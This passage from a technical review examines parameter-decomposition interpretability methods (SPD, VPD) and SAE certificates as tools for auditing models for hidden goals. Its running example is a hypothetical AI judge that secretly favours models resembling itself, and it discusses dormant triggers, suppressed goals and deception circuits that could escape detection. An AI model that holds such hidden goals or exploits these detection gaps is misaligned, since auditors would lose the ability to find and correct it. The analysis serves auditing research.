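Random masks are a weaker test when many small effects cancel. In the earlier example, half of the 1,000 supposedly unused parts raise a logit slightly and the rest lower it. Random masks would typically move that logit by about 0.09. If it started at 4, they would produce an average KL divergence of about 0.00007 nats, while removing only the 500 parts that raise it would produce 1.2 nats. When Bushnaq and colleagues introduced VPD in 2026, they noted that no application of SPD had yet measured how well the output is preserved under ablations chosen to do damage.

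### Results on the superposition models

On the models where Bushnaq and colleagues could compare the parts directly with the columns of the weight matrix, SPD recovered those columns almost perfectly. In the table, the size ratio is the average length of the recovered columns divided by that of the originals.

| Network | APD cosine similarity | APD size ratio | SPD cosine similarity | SPD size ratio |
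|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions, hidden identity | not recovered | – | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions, hidden identity | not recovered | – | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD's parts were probably too small because its simplicity loss penalises the size of the weights. SPD penalises only the importance values. An importance of 0.95 means that up to 5% of a subcomponent can be removed, but the subcomponent keeps its full size.

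The hidden-identity networks have an extra identity matrix between their two main layers. This matrix leaves its input unchanged, but it is a useful test because it is a single mechanism with a rank above one. In the smaller network, SPD found five subcomponents for the features and two for the identity matrix. The two are not meaningful individually, since many pairs add up to the same matrix, but they belong together because they are active on nearly every input. A transcoder could keep splitting such a map into ever finer latents, whereas with extra subcomponents, SPD's sum would no longer match the original matrix.

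SPD also handled networks whose neurons were spread over two or three layers, while APD had struggled with more than two. But these results depended on the random seed, so after one successful run, the next might not find the same parts.

### A plausible split of the output matrix

In the compressed-computation network, one matrix feeds the 50 neurons and another turns their values into outputs. APD and SPD both split the input matrix into 100 parts, one for each function. APD also split the output matrix into 100 parts that roughly matched the functions. SPD found 50 subcomponents there, many of which were active even when the input contained a single feature. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that these subcomponents form one part of rank 50, which is the whole matrix.

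Before running SPD, they did not know which of these answers to expect. They now believe that APD's answer was wrong because k was poorly chosen. If k allows about one component for each active input, it leaves no room for another that is always active, so APD would have to cut the shared matrix into slices and attach one to each function.

The mistaken decomposition looked convincing because its components added up to the network's weights, each had an obvious meaning, and removing unrelated ones hardly affected the output. The main warning sign was that some components partly performed a second function, which did not happen with SPD. An auditor relying on it could have reported that the output matrix contains 100 separate mechanisms with 100 harmless purposes. If SPD is right, the matrix is a single map that passes on whatever the neurons compute, including combinations that never occurred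 in the training data.

SPD's decomposition depends on a setting too. When β₃ was too high, SPD also split the output matrix into roughly one subcomponent per function. The importance values then fell far below 1 and the reconstruction losses rose, so an auditor would have had some warning. But the researchers could also check the result at each setting against the 100 parts they expected in the input matrix, and nobody auditing a real model would have such a list.

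In the comments on the post where Bushnaq and colleagues announced SPD, a reader objected that the method had revealed nothing about the output matrix, which was the interesting one. The reader had hoped for subcomponents corresponding to individual results. A co-author replied that if a network applies one linear map to everything, a decomposition should leave that map whole. The co-author argued that networks that compute in superposition probably do use their output matrices this way, because reading out each result separately adds a lot of noise. The co-author had assumed the opposite in earlier theoretical work and had since accepted a correction.

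This is a good defence of SPD's accuracy, but it doesn't make the result easier to audit. A rank-50 part that is active on every input may describe the network correctly and still be very hard to interpret. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* raises the possibility that real models have a core of mechanisms that are active on every input, and leaves open whether that core could be broken down further.

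The discussion also cast doubt on how much the 100 parts of the input matrix reveal. The network's 100 inputs arrive along 100 linearly independent directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, so any matrix that reads them can be written as a sum of 100 rank-one parts, each responding to just one input. The author accepted the algebra but did not agree that it makes the directions equivalent to perpendicular ones for a network that has to learn them. Still, one could split a matrix of random numbers in the same way, so finding a part for each input is little evidence of what the network does with it.

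### What the compressed-computation network computes

The network may not compute what its designers thought, even though its mechanisms were supposed to be known. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) argue that its apparent ability to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons comes from an unintended feature of its design.

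The network has a direct route from input to output, which passes through a fixed random matrix E and then its transpose. If the two cancelled exactly, this route would supply the x in x + ReLU(x), and the neurons would only have to supply ReLU(x). They don't quite cancel, so the neurons must produce

ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − EᵀE

M mixes a little of each input into the targets for the others. This mixing seems to be the source of the network's advantage, even though one might expect it to make the task harder.

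The simplest strategy would be to compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the other 50. With inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the mean squared error on an ignored function is

½ × ∫ ReLU(x)² dx = 1/6

and the average over all 100 functions is 0.083. The trained network reaches about 0.06, according to the 2025 post in which Bhagat and colleagues first reported the result. If it did so by sharing neurons cleverly among the functions, it should still beat 0.083 without the mixing. It did not when the researchers set M to zero and trained on sparse inputs. A network first trained with the mixing also went straight back to the simple strategy's loss when its training continued without it. Increasing the size of M lowered the loss, up to a point.

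Bhagat and colleagues have not fully worked out what the network does instead. They found that its neurons mostly use the 50 leading directions of M. They also built a network by hand from M, which beats the simple strategy but doesn't match the trained network.

This makes the recovery of "100 known mechanisms" weaker evidence for SPD, because the network may not have 100 such mechanisms. It doesn't show that SPD's decomposition is wrong, since a method for splitting weights should work whatever the network computes. In the comment thread, SPD's author conceded that the network was not as good a test as the team had hoped. The same doubt probably applies to the tests with neurons spread over several layers, which use the same task and a similar direct route. It doesn't apply to the superposition and hidden-identity models, which are now the best evidence that SPD finds the right parts.

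*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) improves the test by removing the direct route and training the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. This penalizes large errors so heavily that the network learns all 100 functions about equally well, rather than ignoring half of them.

The researchers also worked out most of how the network does this. Each input activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and the output matrix approximately reverses the input matrix. When they moved one input's neuron values onto another input's combination, the network usually produced the second input's output. A simplified version with the same combinations and only three adjustable numbers had a loss 13% higher than the trained network's. They plan to test APD and SPD on this network but have not reported results, so it is not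 yet known whether either method can recover a mechanism that shares neurons among functions.

### Small transformers

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended SPD to networks that process sequences of tokens. The original importance predictor uses information from only one token at a time. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", it might have to give both occurrences of "bank" the same importance, although the second probably matters more for what follows. The paper therefore lets the predictor use information from the other tokens too.

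The first network decomposed was a two-layer attention network trained on a copying task. A special token appears somewhere in a random sequence and again at the end, and the network must predict the token that followed its first appearance. The solution, known as an induction head, takes two steps. The first layer records, at each position, which token came before it. At the final position, the second layer uses this record to locate the token that followed the special token's first appearance, and copies it.

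SPD recovered this circuit with one subcomponent in each of five matrices and 11 in the sixth, which carries the identity of the copied token. The sixth probably needed more because the network has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The decomposed network reproduced the output almost exactly, but its attention pattern differed from the original by 0.385 nats in the first layer and 0.002 in the second. The first-layer difference may be harmless, since only one token's attention matters there.

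Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Only 96 subcomponents were active. Two in the first MLP block were specific to Bryant's name and one to Woods's. Suppressing these directions in the original model made the correct sport much less likely and had little effect on 100 other factual sentences. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit had removed the link from athlete to sport but left the reverse link. Showing that a model has lost a piece of knowledge therefore requires asking for it in more than one way.

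Most of the model's weights are irrelevant to two sentences, so training can build a new mechanism out of them instead of recovering the original one. For instance, a few subcomponents in the last layer could output "golf" directly. Christensen and Smith saw signs of this and added losses that replace only a random selection of layers at a time, so that a new mechanism can't depend on the rest of the decomposition being present. They acknowledge that their tests are small, specific to these tasks and mostly based on ablation, and that the true mechanisms are hard to establish even in toy transformers. They also warn that an attention layer with no active subcomponents in its query and key matrices still has an effect, because it attends equally to every token.

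*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) identifies a more basic problem with using a few prompts. The prompts produce activations in only a few directions, so the subcomponents can take any values in the other directions. When Vigouroux and Sharkey ran SPD on just one of the five input features in the small hidden-identity network, SPD got the weights for that feature right and filled in the rest arbitrarily.

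Vigouroux and Sharkey saw the consequences in a 12-layer language model decomposed on the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The subcomponents reproduced the model's answers to both prompts, but removing them badly disrupted its predictions on general text. Christensen and Smith's edits had seemed to cause much less disruption, perhaps because of their extra losses. But they checked the edits on 100 short facts, whereas Vigouroux and Sharkey looked at the worst 1% of more than 100,000 tokens.

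Vigouroux and Sharkey also trained on general text and gave each matrix a catch-all part for everything the chosen prompts don't use, which greatly reduced the side effects. This method suits an auditor who wants to understand one behaviour, but a hidden goal that the prompts don't trigger would end up in the catch-all part, which nobody examines.

Backup mechanisms can also end up in the catch-all. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small network in which either of two attention layers could copy a number without the other. The decomposition left many of the copying parts in the catch-all because the other copying parts were enough to produce the right output. They expect the same problem in ordinary SPD, since it also uses as few parts as possible to reproduce the output.

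An auditor can look for such backups with a simple version of Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which removes one subcomponent at a time from the full model and from a reduced model made only of the active parts. If a removal damages the reduced model much more than the full model, that suggests the full model has a backup. The comparison is reliable only when the backup makes up for the loss almost completely, so it works for only a small fraction of subcomponents.

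## Splitting a language model's weights under worst-case ablation

SPD's random masks rarely expose effects that cancel each other out, like those of the 1,000 supposedly unused parts. VPD, which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in April 2026, adds a search for the most damaging removals. It was the first method in this family to split up every layer of a language model.

### The remainder and the search

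VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents, importance values g and masks m = g + (1 − g)r. Its first change concerns the sum. Subcomponents that come out of training never add up to the original matrix W exactly, so VPD defines a remainder for each matrix:

Δ = W − (u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ)

By definition, the subcomponents and Δ sum exactly to the original weights. VPD fixes the importance of Δ at 0, so the decomposition is trained to preserve the model's output on every input when Δ is partly or fully removed. Unlike a subcomponent, Δ can have any rank and could therefore perform a lot of computation, so VPD also penalises its size.

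The second change is that VPD searches for harmful values of r, in addition to drawing them at random as SPD does. It repeatedly calculates how the KL divergence between the masked and original outputs would change with each r, and adjusts every r to increase the divergence. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 has a mask of 1 whatever r is, so the search can only do damage through subcomponents that the decomposition rates as at least partly unnecessary. During training, VPD carries the values of r over from one batch of text to the next and updates them three times per batch, which takes less computation than starting again. To evaluate a finished decomposition, the researchers start a new search on each batch and give it more steps, in case training has produced a decomposition that leaves the long-running search stuck.

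The full loss has five terms:

| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case reconstruction | KL divergence when the search picks the masks | 0.5 |
| Random reconstruction | KL divergence when the masks are random | 0.5 |
| Importance | The sum of g^p over all subcomponents | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | An extra charge for subcomponents that many tokens need | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | The mean squared weight in Δ | 10,000,000 |

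The frequency term is also new. Bushnaq and colleagues had noticed that one rank-one piece sometimes did two unrelated jobs, one when its input was positive and another when it was negative. The importance term doesn't favor separating them, because one of the two halves would be needed whenever the combined piece is. The frequency term adds a penalty of g^p × log₂(1 + S) for each subcomponent on each token, where S is the sum of that subcomponent's g^p over the batch. A subcomponent with full importance on 1,000 tokens therefore has a total penalty of 1,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 9,970. Splitting it into two subcomponents with full importance on 500 tokens each lowers the total to about 8,970.

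### A lookup table that explains nothing

To justify requiring that unused parts be removable in every combination, Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition that anyone could build without looking inside the network. For each training input x, it has a made-up component θₓ that produces the network's output on x by itself. This component has an importance of 1 on x and 0 on every other input. One last component equals the network's weights minus the sum of the made-up components, and has an importance of 0 on every input.

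This decomposition adds up to the network's weights, needs only one component per input and reproduces every output exactly. But it is a lookup table of the training data, and would not show how the network computes its answers or what it does with a new input. In such a decomposition of the judge, each component except the last would cover one review and its grade. None of these would compare the judge with the model under review, so an auditor would find no favouritism. The judge's real mechanism would be in the last component, which is never counted as important.

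The table passes any test that removes all the unimportant components at once, because each θₓ works alone. It fails when some of them stay, because on input x a few hundred leftover components would add their own unrelated weights to θₓ and wreck the output. A decomposition that works no matter which unimportant components are removed can't contain components that work only when the others are gone.

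Random masks would be enough to expose the lookup table. The worst-case search matters more when a few parts cancel. Suppose one part of the judge raises the logit for a passing grade by 4 whenever the model under review resembles the judge, and a second part lowers it by 4 in the same cases unless the review contains a certain phrase. On ordinary reviews the two cancel and the judge looks fair. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that tests only joint removal could call both unimportant. VPD's search can remove the second alone, which raises the probability of a passing grade from 50% to 98.2%, and training then has to mark the parts as important. The auditor would find the favouritism on ordinary reviews without having seen the phrase. The search can expose a goal that is active but suppressed, but not one that is inactive.

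The requirement also lets an auditor combine findings. If one set of parts accounts for the output on one input, and another set does so on a second input, the two sets together should account for both outputs, since each set only adds parts that the other input doesn't need. Without the requirement, an auditor who had explained a thousand reviews one at a time couldn't combine those explanations into an account of the judge.

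### What the important parts reproduce

The researchers trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 of these were "alive", meaning their average importance was above one millionth. On average, a token used 205 of the live subcomponents, or about 2%. The subcomponents of the query and key matrices were mostly spread over several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would show only parts of them.

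The decomposition leaves out the embedding and unembedding matrices, which turn tokens into vectors and the final vectors into predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues write in their announcement post that they decomposed 28 million parameters, so more than half of the model's parameters are left out. The embedding and unembedding matrices are easier to inspect than the others because each row belongs to a known token. But if a rare string triggers a hidden goal, the trigger depends on the rows for that string's tokens, and the auditor has to check those rows separately.

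To see how much the subcomponents capture, the researchers removed the remainder and ran the model with several kinds of mask:

| What the model keeps | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
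| Each in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Pretraining compute recovered is the share of the original training run that the model needed to predict text as well as the important subcomponents do. The model trained for 100,000 steps, so 11.8% means that the subcomponents predict text about as well as the model did after 11,800 steps. A model improves quickly at first and slowly later, so a loss increase of only 0.01 nats corresponds to 18% of the compute. Bushnaq had earlier criticised the more common "loss recovered" measure in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* because readers can't interpret it without the original loss and the baseline, which papers don't always report.

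Few papers report the compute measure. The only comparison Bushnaq and colleagues found was an SAE with 16 million latents on a single layer of GPT-4, which recovered 10%. VPD replaced every layer and did about as well or better, but on a far smaller model. The comparison also assumes that GPT-4 and the smaller model used their training compute about equally efficiently.

An auditor who reads only the parts marked as important on each token is relying on the fourth row, where the loss is 0.23 nats higher than the original model's. The parts the auditor skips, including the remainder, therefore matter to the predictions. The drastic mechanism in the earlier example, which acts on one token in a million, added only 0.00001 nats to the average loss, so a gap of 0.23 nats could contain many such mechanisms.

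Training on this row directly would easily improve it, and the lookup table would score 100% on it. Bushnaq and colleagues chose not to train on it, and say that almost perfect scores with only the important parts are trivial to achieve and wouldn't show that a decomposition had captured more of the computation.

### What the search finds after 160 steps

The worst-case results depend heavily on how long the search runs:

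| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For scale, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would differ from the original by at most ln(50,277), or 10.8 nats. After 160 steps, the search makes the model much worse than that by removing only parts the decomposition marks as unnecessary. Training against the search does help. Without it, the researchers found, the search could make a decomposition perform worse than random guessing, and a control run with otherwise identical settings was much less robust.

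Bushnaq and colleagues say they would like more robustness than this, but argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. Their toy example is a network with more circuits in a layer than neurons. On any input most of these circuits are inactive, but each still leaks a little noise into the output. The leaks have random signs and largely cancel. An unrestricted search could remove every circuit whose leak is negative and keep all the positive ones, so that the remaining noise added up and ruined the output. To withstand such a search, a decomposition would have to mark every circuit as important on every input, which would defeat its purpose. The 1,000 small parts from earlier behave the same way.

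They therefore restrict the search in evaluation to one set of values for r across all the passages in a batch. A leak that is positive on one passage is probably negative on another, so the search gains little from noise and can only make progress through flaws that affect many passages at once. They also propose a practical standard that a decomposition should be robust to the ablations people will realistically perform, on the inputs they care about. For example, someone who wants to delete a model's knowledge of biology will use one particular mask, which is very unlikely to be tuned to the noise on some unrelated input.

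This is a good argument for editing, but a weaker one for claiming absence. The search behind the table already worked under the restriction, sharing values across 128 passages of 512 tokens each, so noise peculiar to single passages is a poor explanation for an average divergence of 25 nats. The search controls tens of thousands of values, so it could still fit some noise. Bushnaq and colleagues nonetheless list the result among the method's limitations, and suspect that much more robustness is achievable.

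The practical standard also assumes that a person chooses what to remove. An auditor wants to know about the intact model, in which every part is present and the input determines what each part does. A successful attack shows that the supposedly unused parts can have large effects, which offset one another on the text tested. If those effects are random leaks, they will probably offset one another on other text too. But if one mechanism is suppressing another, as in the example of the phrase, a new input could stop the suppression. Bushnaq and colleagues concede part of this point. They say the inactive circuits in their toy case are somewhat involved in the output, so a description that omits them is mostly rather than fully faithful.

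An auditor could try to tell the two explanations apart by examining the masks that caused the damage. If thousands of parts each contribute a little, the toy case is a plausible model of the damage. If restoring a handful of parts undoes most of it, those parts are worth examining closely, regardless of their importance values.

### Transcoders, seeds and larger models

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with single-layer and multi-layer transcoders by replacing all four MLP blocks at once. When each method used its standard training loss, VPD raised cross-entropy less than the transcoders did for a given number of active parts. This held whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per MLP block or total active parameters.

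The standard losses favour VPD in this comparison because VPD trains on the network's output, while the transcoders train on activations. Transcoders trained on the output could beat VPD, but only in the arrangement they had trained for. VPD's increase stayed between about 0.32 and 0.42 in every arrangement, so VPD does well on the test proposed earlier for decompositions that replace several layers.

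VPD also seems not to split broad parts into narrower ones when given more subcomponents. When the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the usual number, the number that became active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The transcoders used almost all the latents they were given. However, VPD runs with different random seeds found only partly similar subcomponents. The average similarity between best matches was 0.48 for the directions they write to and 0.52 for the directions they read from, compared with 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained on output were slightly less consistent across seeds, and those trained on activations were more consistent. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a space of equally faithful decompositions. If so, an auditor who finds no part for favouritism in one run should at least check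 several others.

The post announcing VPD described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. Five months later, Cao and colleagues reported poor results for VPD on single matrices from larger models. In one test, a language model was given four passages on which a subcomponent was active and one taken from another subcomponent, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would score 20%. VPD's subcomponents scored 37% on GPT-2 small, 20% on Gemma-2-2B and 22% on Qwen-3-8B, while those from Cao and colleagues' own method scored between 57% and 68%. Cao and colleagues also removed the VPD subcomponents that seemed to affect chosen SAE latents most. The effect was no more concentrated on those latents than when they removed random subcomponents.

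Bushnaq and colleagues found VPD's subcomponents about as coherent as standard transcoder latents on their own model, provided they ignored importance values below 0.1. Cao and colleagues applied the same filter and still got scores near chance on the two larger models. Better results may be possible, because Cao and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and VPD's developers say several of its settings usually need extensive tuning for each new model. Nobody has yet shown that VPD gives readable parts in a model large enough to serve as the judge.

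### Editing one subcomponent

A direct way to test an interpretation of a subcomponent is to edit the subcomponent and see whether the model changes as predicted. Bushnaq and colleagues chose one in layer 2 that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley, but not on colons elsewhere. They kept the direction it reads from and replaced the direction it writes to with one that promotes the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

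They compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small adjustment to a matrix, applied to the same matrix. A LoRA trained on ten examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon, but more on the rest of the text. One trained on 947 examples had fewer in both places. The researchers call their example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents.

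The edit is reasonable evidence that this subcomponent does what its label suggests, but not that it does so alone. Five others in the same matrix also responded to emoticons. Similarly, an auditor who found and disabled one part for favouritism wouldn't know from that whether other parts also produce it.

In a harder edit to their 12-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the output directions of subcomponents specific to the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The model then completed the first prompt with "pd" and the second with "np", and its predictions on most other tokens changed by less than 0.1 nats. Training had not rewarded subcomponents for surviving a swap, so this is better evidence than another successful ablation. They tried only two pairs of subcomponents, and the swap worked on both. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a small hackathon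 study, fine-tuned VPD's 67-million-parameter model through chosen subcomponents, and results improved immediately when it kept only the subcomponent whose label mentioned German and nothing else.

### From a list of parts to a computation

To study how subcomponents work together, Bushnaq and colleagues drew attribution graphs, in which each node is a subcomponent and each edge estimates how strongly one influences another. One graph shows how subcomponents contribute to predicting a closing angle bracket after an opening bracket, "u", a comma and "v". The model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547.

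When the researchers looked for the smallest set of parts that made this prediction with everything else scaled by its importance, they got a graph of 14 subcomponents. Removing two of them from the full model cut the probability to 0.046, so the graph included parts that the model does use for this prediction. But the graph's prediction failed completely under worst-case masks. When they used the worst-case search to choose the nodes, the graph became far more intricate, with 162 subcomponents even for a simpler version of the prompt that stopped after "u". In their announcement, they say this casts doubt on the subnetworks that most other methods find, because those methods use random ablations or remove as much as they can.

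Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that even the larger graphs don't fully account for the computation. One can't calculate the model's output from an attribution graph, because an edge gives the strength of one node's influence on another but not the function that connects them. In the earlier example of the judge that compares writing styles by multiplying two harmless latents, with a logit of 4ab, a graph could show that both latents affect the grade but not that the network multiplies them. The strengths can also be wrong, because they come from slopes, which underestimate influence when an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one token.

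Understanding the connections means working out how subcomponents combine inside neurons, each of which may receive input from many subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues roughly measured how often pairs of subcomponents contribute strongly to the same neurons at the same time. Most pairs interacted little, and many of the strong interactions were between related subcomponents or involved a few that interact with almost everything. They call this encouraging but very preliminary.

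### Goals that the training text never triggers

The published experiments on VPD include no hidden goal, but we can infer from the loss that VPD's treatment of such a goal would depend on whether the goal ever acts on the training text.

An end-to-end SAE may drop a goal that acts on a tiny fraction of tokens, because the SAE's latents have to be available on every token. VPD assigns importance token by token, so it can give the goal's subcomponent an importance of 1 only where the goal acts. With the published settings, the penalty for this is about 0.0003 on such a token if the goal acts once in the batch. If the importance were 0 instead, random masks would weaken the judge's logit of 4 and add about 0.07 to the loss on that token. Keeping the goal therefore gives a lower loss, however rare the goal is. Training covered about 13 billion tokens, so a goal that acts on one token in a billion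 would act about 13 times, though the network that predicts importance might not learn to recognise it from so few examples.

This protection doesn't extend to a goal that never acts on the training text. VPD's search varies the ablations but takes its inputs from the dataset, so it can't help with the judge whose weights are (0, 8, 8). As with SPD, no mask on the dormant third weight changes the output, and the weight's importance settles at 0, which would be correct for every input used in training. An ablation can sometimes activate a dormant mechanism by accident, by pushing later layers into unusual states, but the loss isn't designed to make this happen.

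The subcomponents and the remainder must add up to the original weights, so no weight can vanish. Leaving a weight of 8 in the remainder would add about 23 to the loss, far more than the reconstruction terms contribute, so training strongly favors moving it into a subcomponent, which could be one that is never active. VPD left about 28,900 subcomponents below its threshold for being alive, and an auditor can count them, rank them by size and look at the largest. The direction a subcomponent writes to may show which outputs it would promote, and the direction it reads from may suggest inputs that would activate it.

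Most of these subcomponents are unlabelled and probably spare capacity. The researchers generated labels only for the 10,000 most often active, because the others gave too few examples. VPD also doesn't shrink inactive subcomponents, so some could have large weights that cancel one another out. Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted version does shrink them, but this moves dormant weights into the catch-all part.

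A large inactive subcomponent is worth investigating, but finding none doesn't rule out a dormant goal, because the goal's weights could still be attached to active subcomponents, as in SPD. VPD's new frequency term can't separate those weights from the active subcomponents, since a part that is never active has a frequency of zero whether or not it is separated. Limiting each subcomponent to rank one makes it harder to attach the whole goal to a single active subcomponent, but the goal could be divided among many.

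The auditor should also examine the remainder, because it could contain a mechanism. Its mean squared weight at the end of training was 0.0000024. Over 28 million weights, the squares add up to about 68, and a rank-one mechanism of size 8 would account for only 64 of that. The remainder is more likely to consist of small errors spread over all the matrices. The auditor can check by calculating its singular values once and seeing whether any are large.

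Even if the auditor happens to find the trigger, the list of important parts may omit the goal, because a separate network predicts which parts are important and was never trained on such an input. This network is also opaque, and its published dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it describes. The auditor can check its predictions by running the model on each suspicious prompt with only the listed parts and comparing the output with the original. A much larger difference on one prompt than on similar prompts would suggest that parts missing from the list affect the output.

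A reader of the announcement raised the opposite worry, that training could make circuits for deception active on a large share of tokens, while VPD looks for parts that are active on few. One of the developers replied that VPD can find parts that are always active, such as a pair of subcomponents that direct attention to the previous token. But the developer expected VPD to have trouble telling circuits apart if many in the same layer ran on every token. Deception circuits of that kind would appear among the important parts, but mixed with everything else the layer always does.

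## Bounds, proofs and parts that leave nothing out

The results for VPD, like those for SAEs, come from samples of text. An auditor who wants a guarantee needs a way to extend these results to untested inputs. Statistical methods can bound the average loss on more text of the same kind, and a proof can cover every input in a defined set. Some researchers prefer to analyze the network's own neurons instead of a learned decomposition, so they have no reconstruction error to bound.

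### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

In June 2026, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal proposed a certificate for SAEs in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*. It uses measurements made with the SAE in place to limit the original model's average loss, in bits per token (one bit is about 0.69 nats). With 95% confidence,

model's loss ≤ proxy loss + loss gap + Δ × mismatch + Δ × s

The proxy loss is the measured loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation at one layer. For this measurement, the SAE may use only a fixed pool of latents, those that ranked among the 64 most active on at least one token of a separate calibration text. The loss gap is the average absolute difference between the loss on a passage with the full SAE and without it. The mismatch is the share of test passages that need a latent outside the pool. Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses, so the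 third term treats each of those passages as having the largest possible error. The last term allows for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative.

Loss normally has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore mix every prediction half and half with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. For Llama-3-8B, which has about 128,000 tokens, this keeps the loss between about 1 and 18 bits, a range of Δ = 16.97 bits.

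For N test passages at 95% confidence, the sampling term is

s = 2√(ln 60/(2N)) + √(ln 120/(2N))

With 10,000 passages, this is 0.0286 + 0.0155, or about 0.044. The slack is therefore 4.4% of the loss range for any model, which for Llama-3-8B is 0.75 bits. With the SAE at layer 30, the four terms add up to

6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.748 ≈ 7.92 bits

The results for all three models, in bits, were:

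| Model and layer | Original loss | Proxy loss | Certified limit, 10,000 passages | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 7.19 | 7.39 | 8.28 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B, layer 12 | 5.94 | 6.41 | 7.72 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 5.30 | 6.21 | 7.92 | 16.97 |

All three limits are "non-vacuous", which here means lower than the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. This is a weak standard. With an SAE at layer 20 of Llama-3-8B, the model's top prediction matched the original's only 36% of the time, but the certificate became non-vacuous with 450,000 passages, even in a stricter version that covers every possible pool of the same size. At layers 4 to 16, no amount of test text would have been enough, because the measured terms alone exceeded the loss of a uniform guess. These layer results may understate how well the SAEs can perform, because they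 were trained with 192 active latents per token but tested with 64.

The certificate is also an indirect way to bound the model's loss. Testing Llama-3-8B without an SAE gives a bound of about 5.50 bits from the same number of passages. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this and say they want to know whether the SAE preserves enough of the model's predictions to support any useful bound.

For an auditor, one advantage of the loss gap over an ordinary cross-entropy increase is that it ignores the sign of the change. In the earlier example, deleting the judge's bias improved its cross-entropy, which made the decomposition look better than perfect. The loss gap would count this improvement as a discrepancy. But it averages the loss over each passage before it discards the sign, so a rise on one token can still cancel a fall on another in the same passage.

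A lot of behaviour could fit within the slack. The test passages were 32 tokens long, so raising the loss by the full 16.97 bits on one token of every passage would raise the average by only 0.53 bits. Behaviour that common would at least show up in the measured terms. But if the judge's favouritism affected only one passage in 1,000, and changed the loss on that passage by the full 16.97 bits, the average would move by 0.017 bits, about a 44th of the slack. At one passage per judgment, the favouritism would still affect 10,000 of the judge's ten million judgments.

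The slack shrinks slowly with more testing, in proportion to 1/√N. Reducing it to 1/100,000 of the loss range would take about 190 billion passages. By contrast, the 3/n rule needs only 300,000 clean samples to limit a behaviour to one case in 100,000, if the auditor can recognise the behaviour. The certificate also applies only to text like the English web text in the test sample. It remained non-vacuous when Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replaced 15% of the tokens at random, but not when they used entirely random tokens.

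### Guarantees for every input in a region

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound the worst-case error instead of measuring the average. They swap words in a sentence for synonyms, record the activations at a given layer, and take the smallest convex region containing them. A verifier, a program that can prove limits on a neural network's output, calculates an upper bound on how far any coordinate of the SAE's reconstruction could be from the true activation anywhere in the region. The largest error found by a separate search for bad cases gives a lower bound, so the true worst case lies between the two.

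For GPT-2's layer 1 SAE, the verifier proved that the error typically stays below 1 in every coordinate. Its bounds were much larger for later layers. The errors found by search also grew, so loose bounds can't be the whole explanation. Further training the layer 6 SAE with the verifier's bound in the loss reduced that bound by about 90%.

A bound on the error at every point in a region is a stronger guarantee than an average error, but the bound must be small to be useful. The judge's small coordinate is always +0.5 or −0.5, so an SAE could erase it completely and still keep every error below 1. The region also surrounds only a single sentence, and a trigger for favouritism could lie far outside it. Verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff check one layer at a time and prove nothing about the effect on the output.

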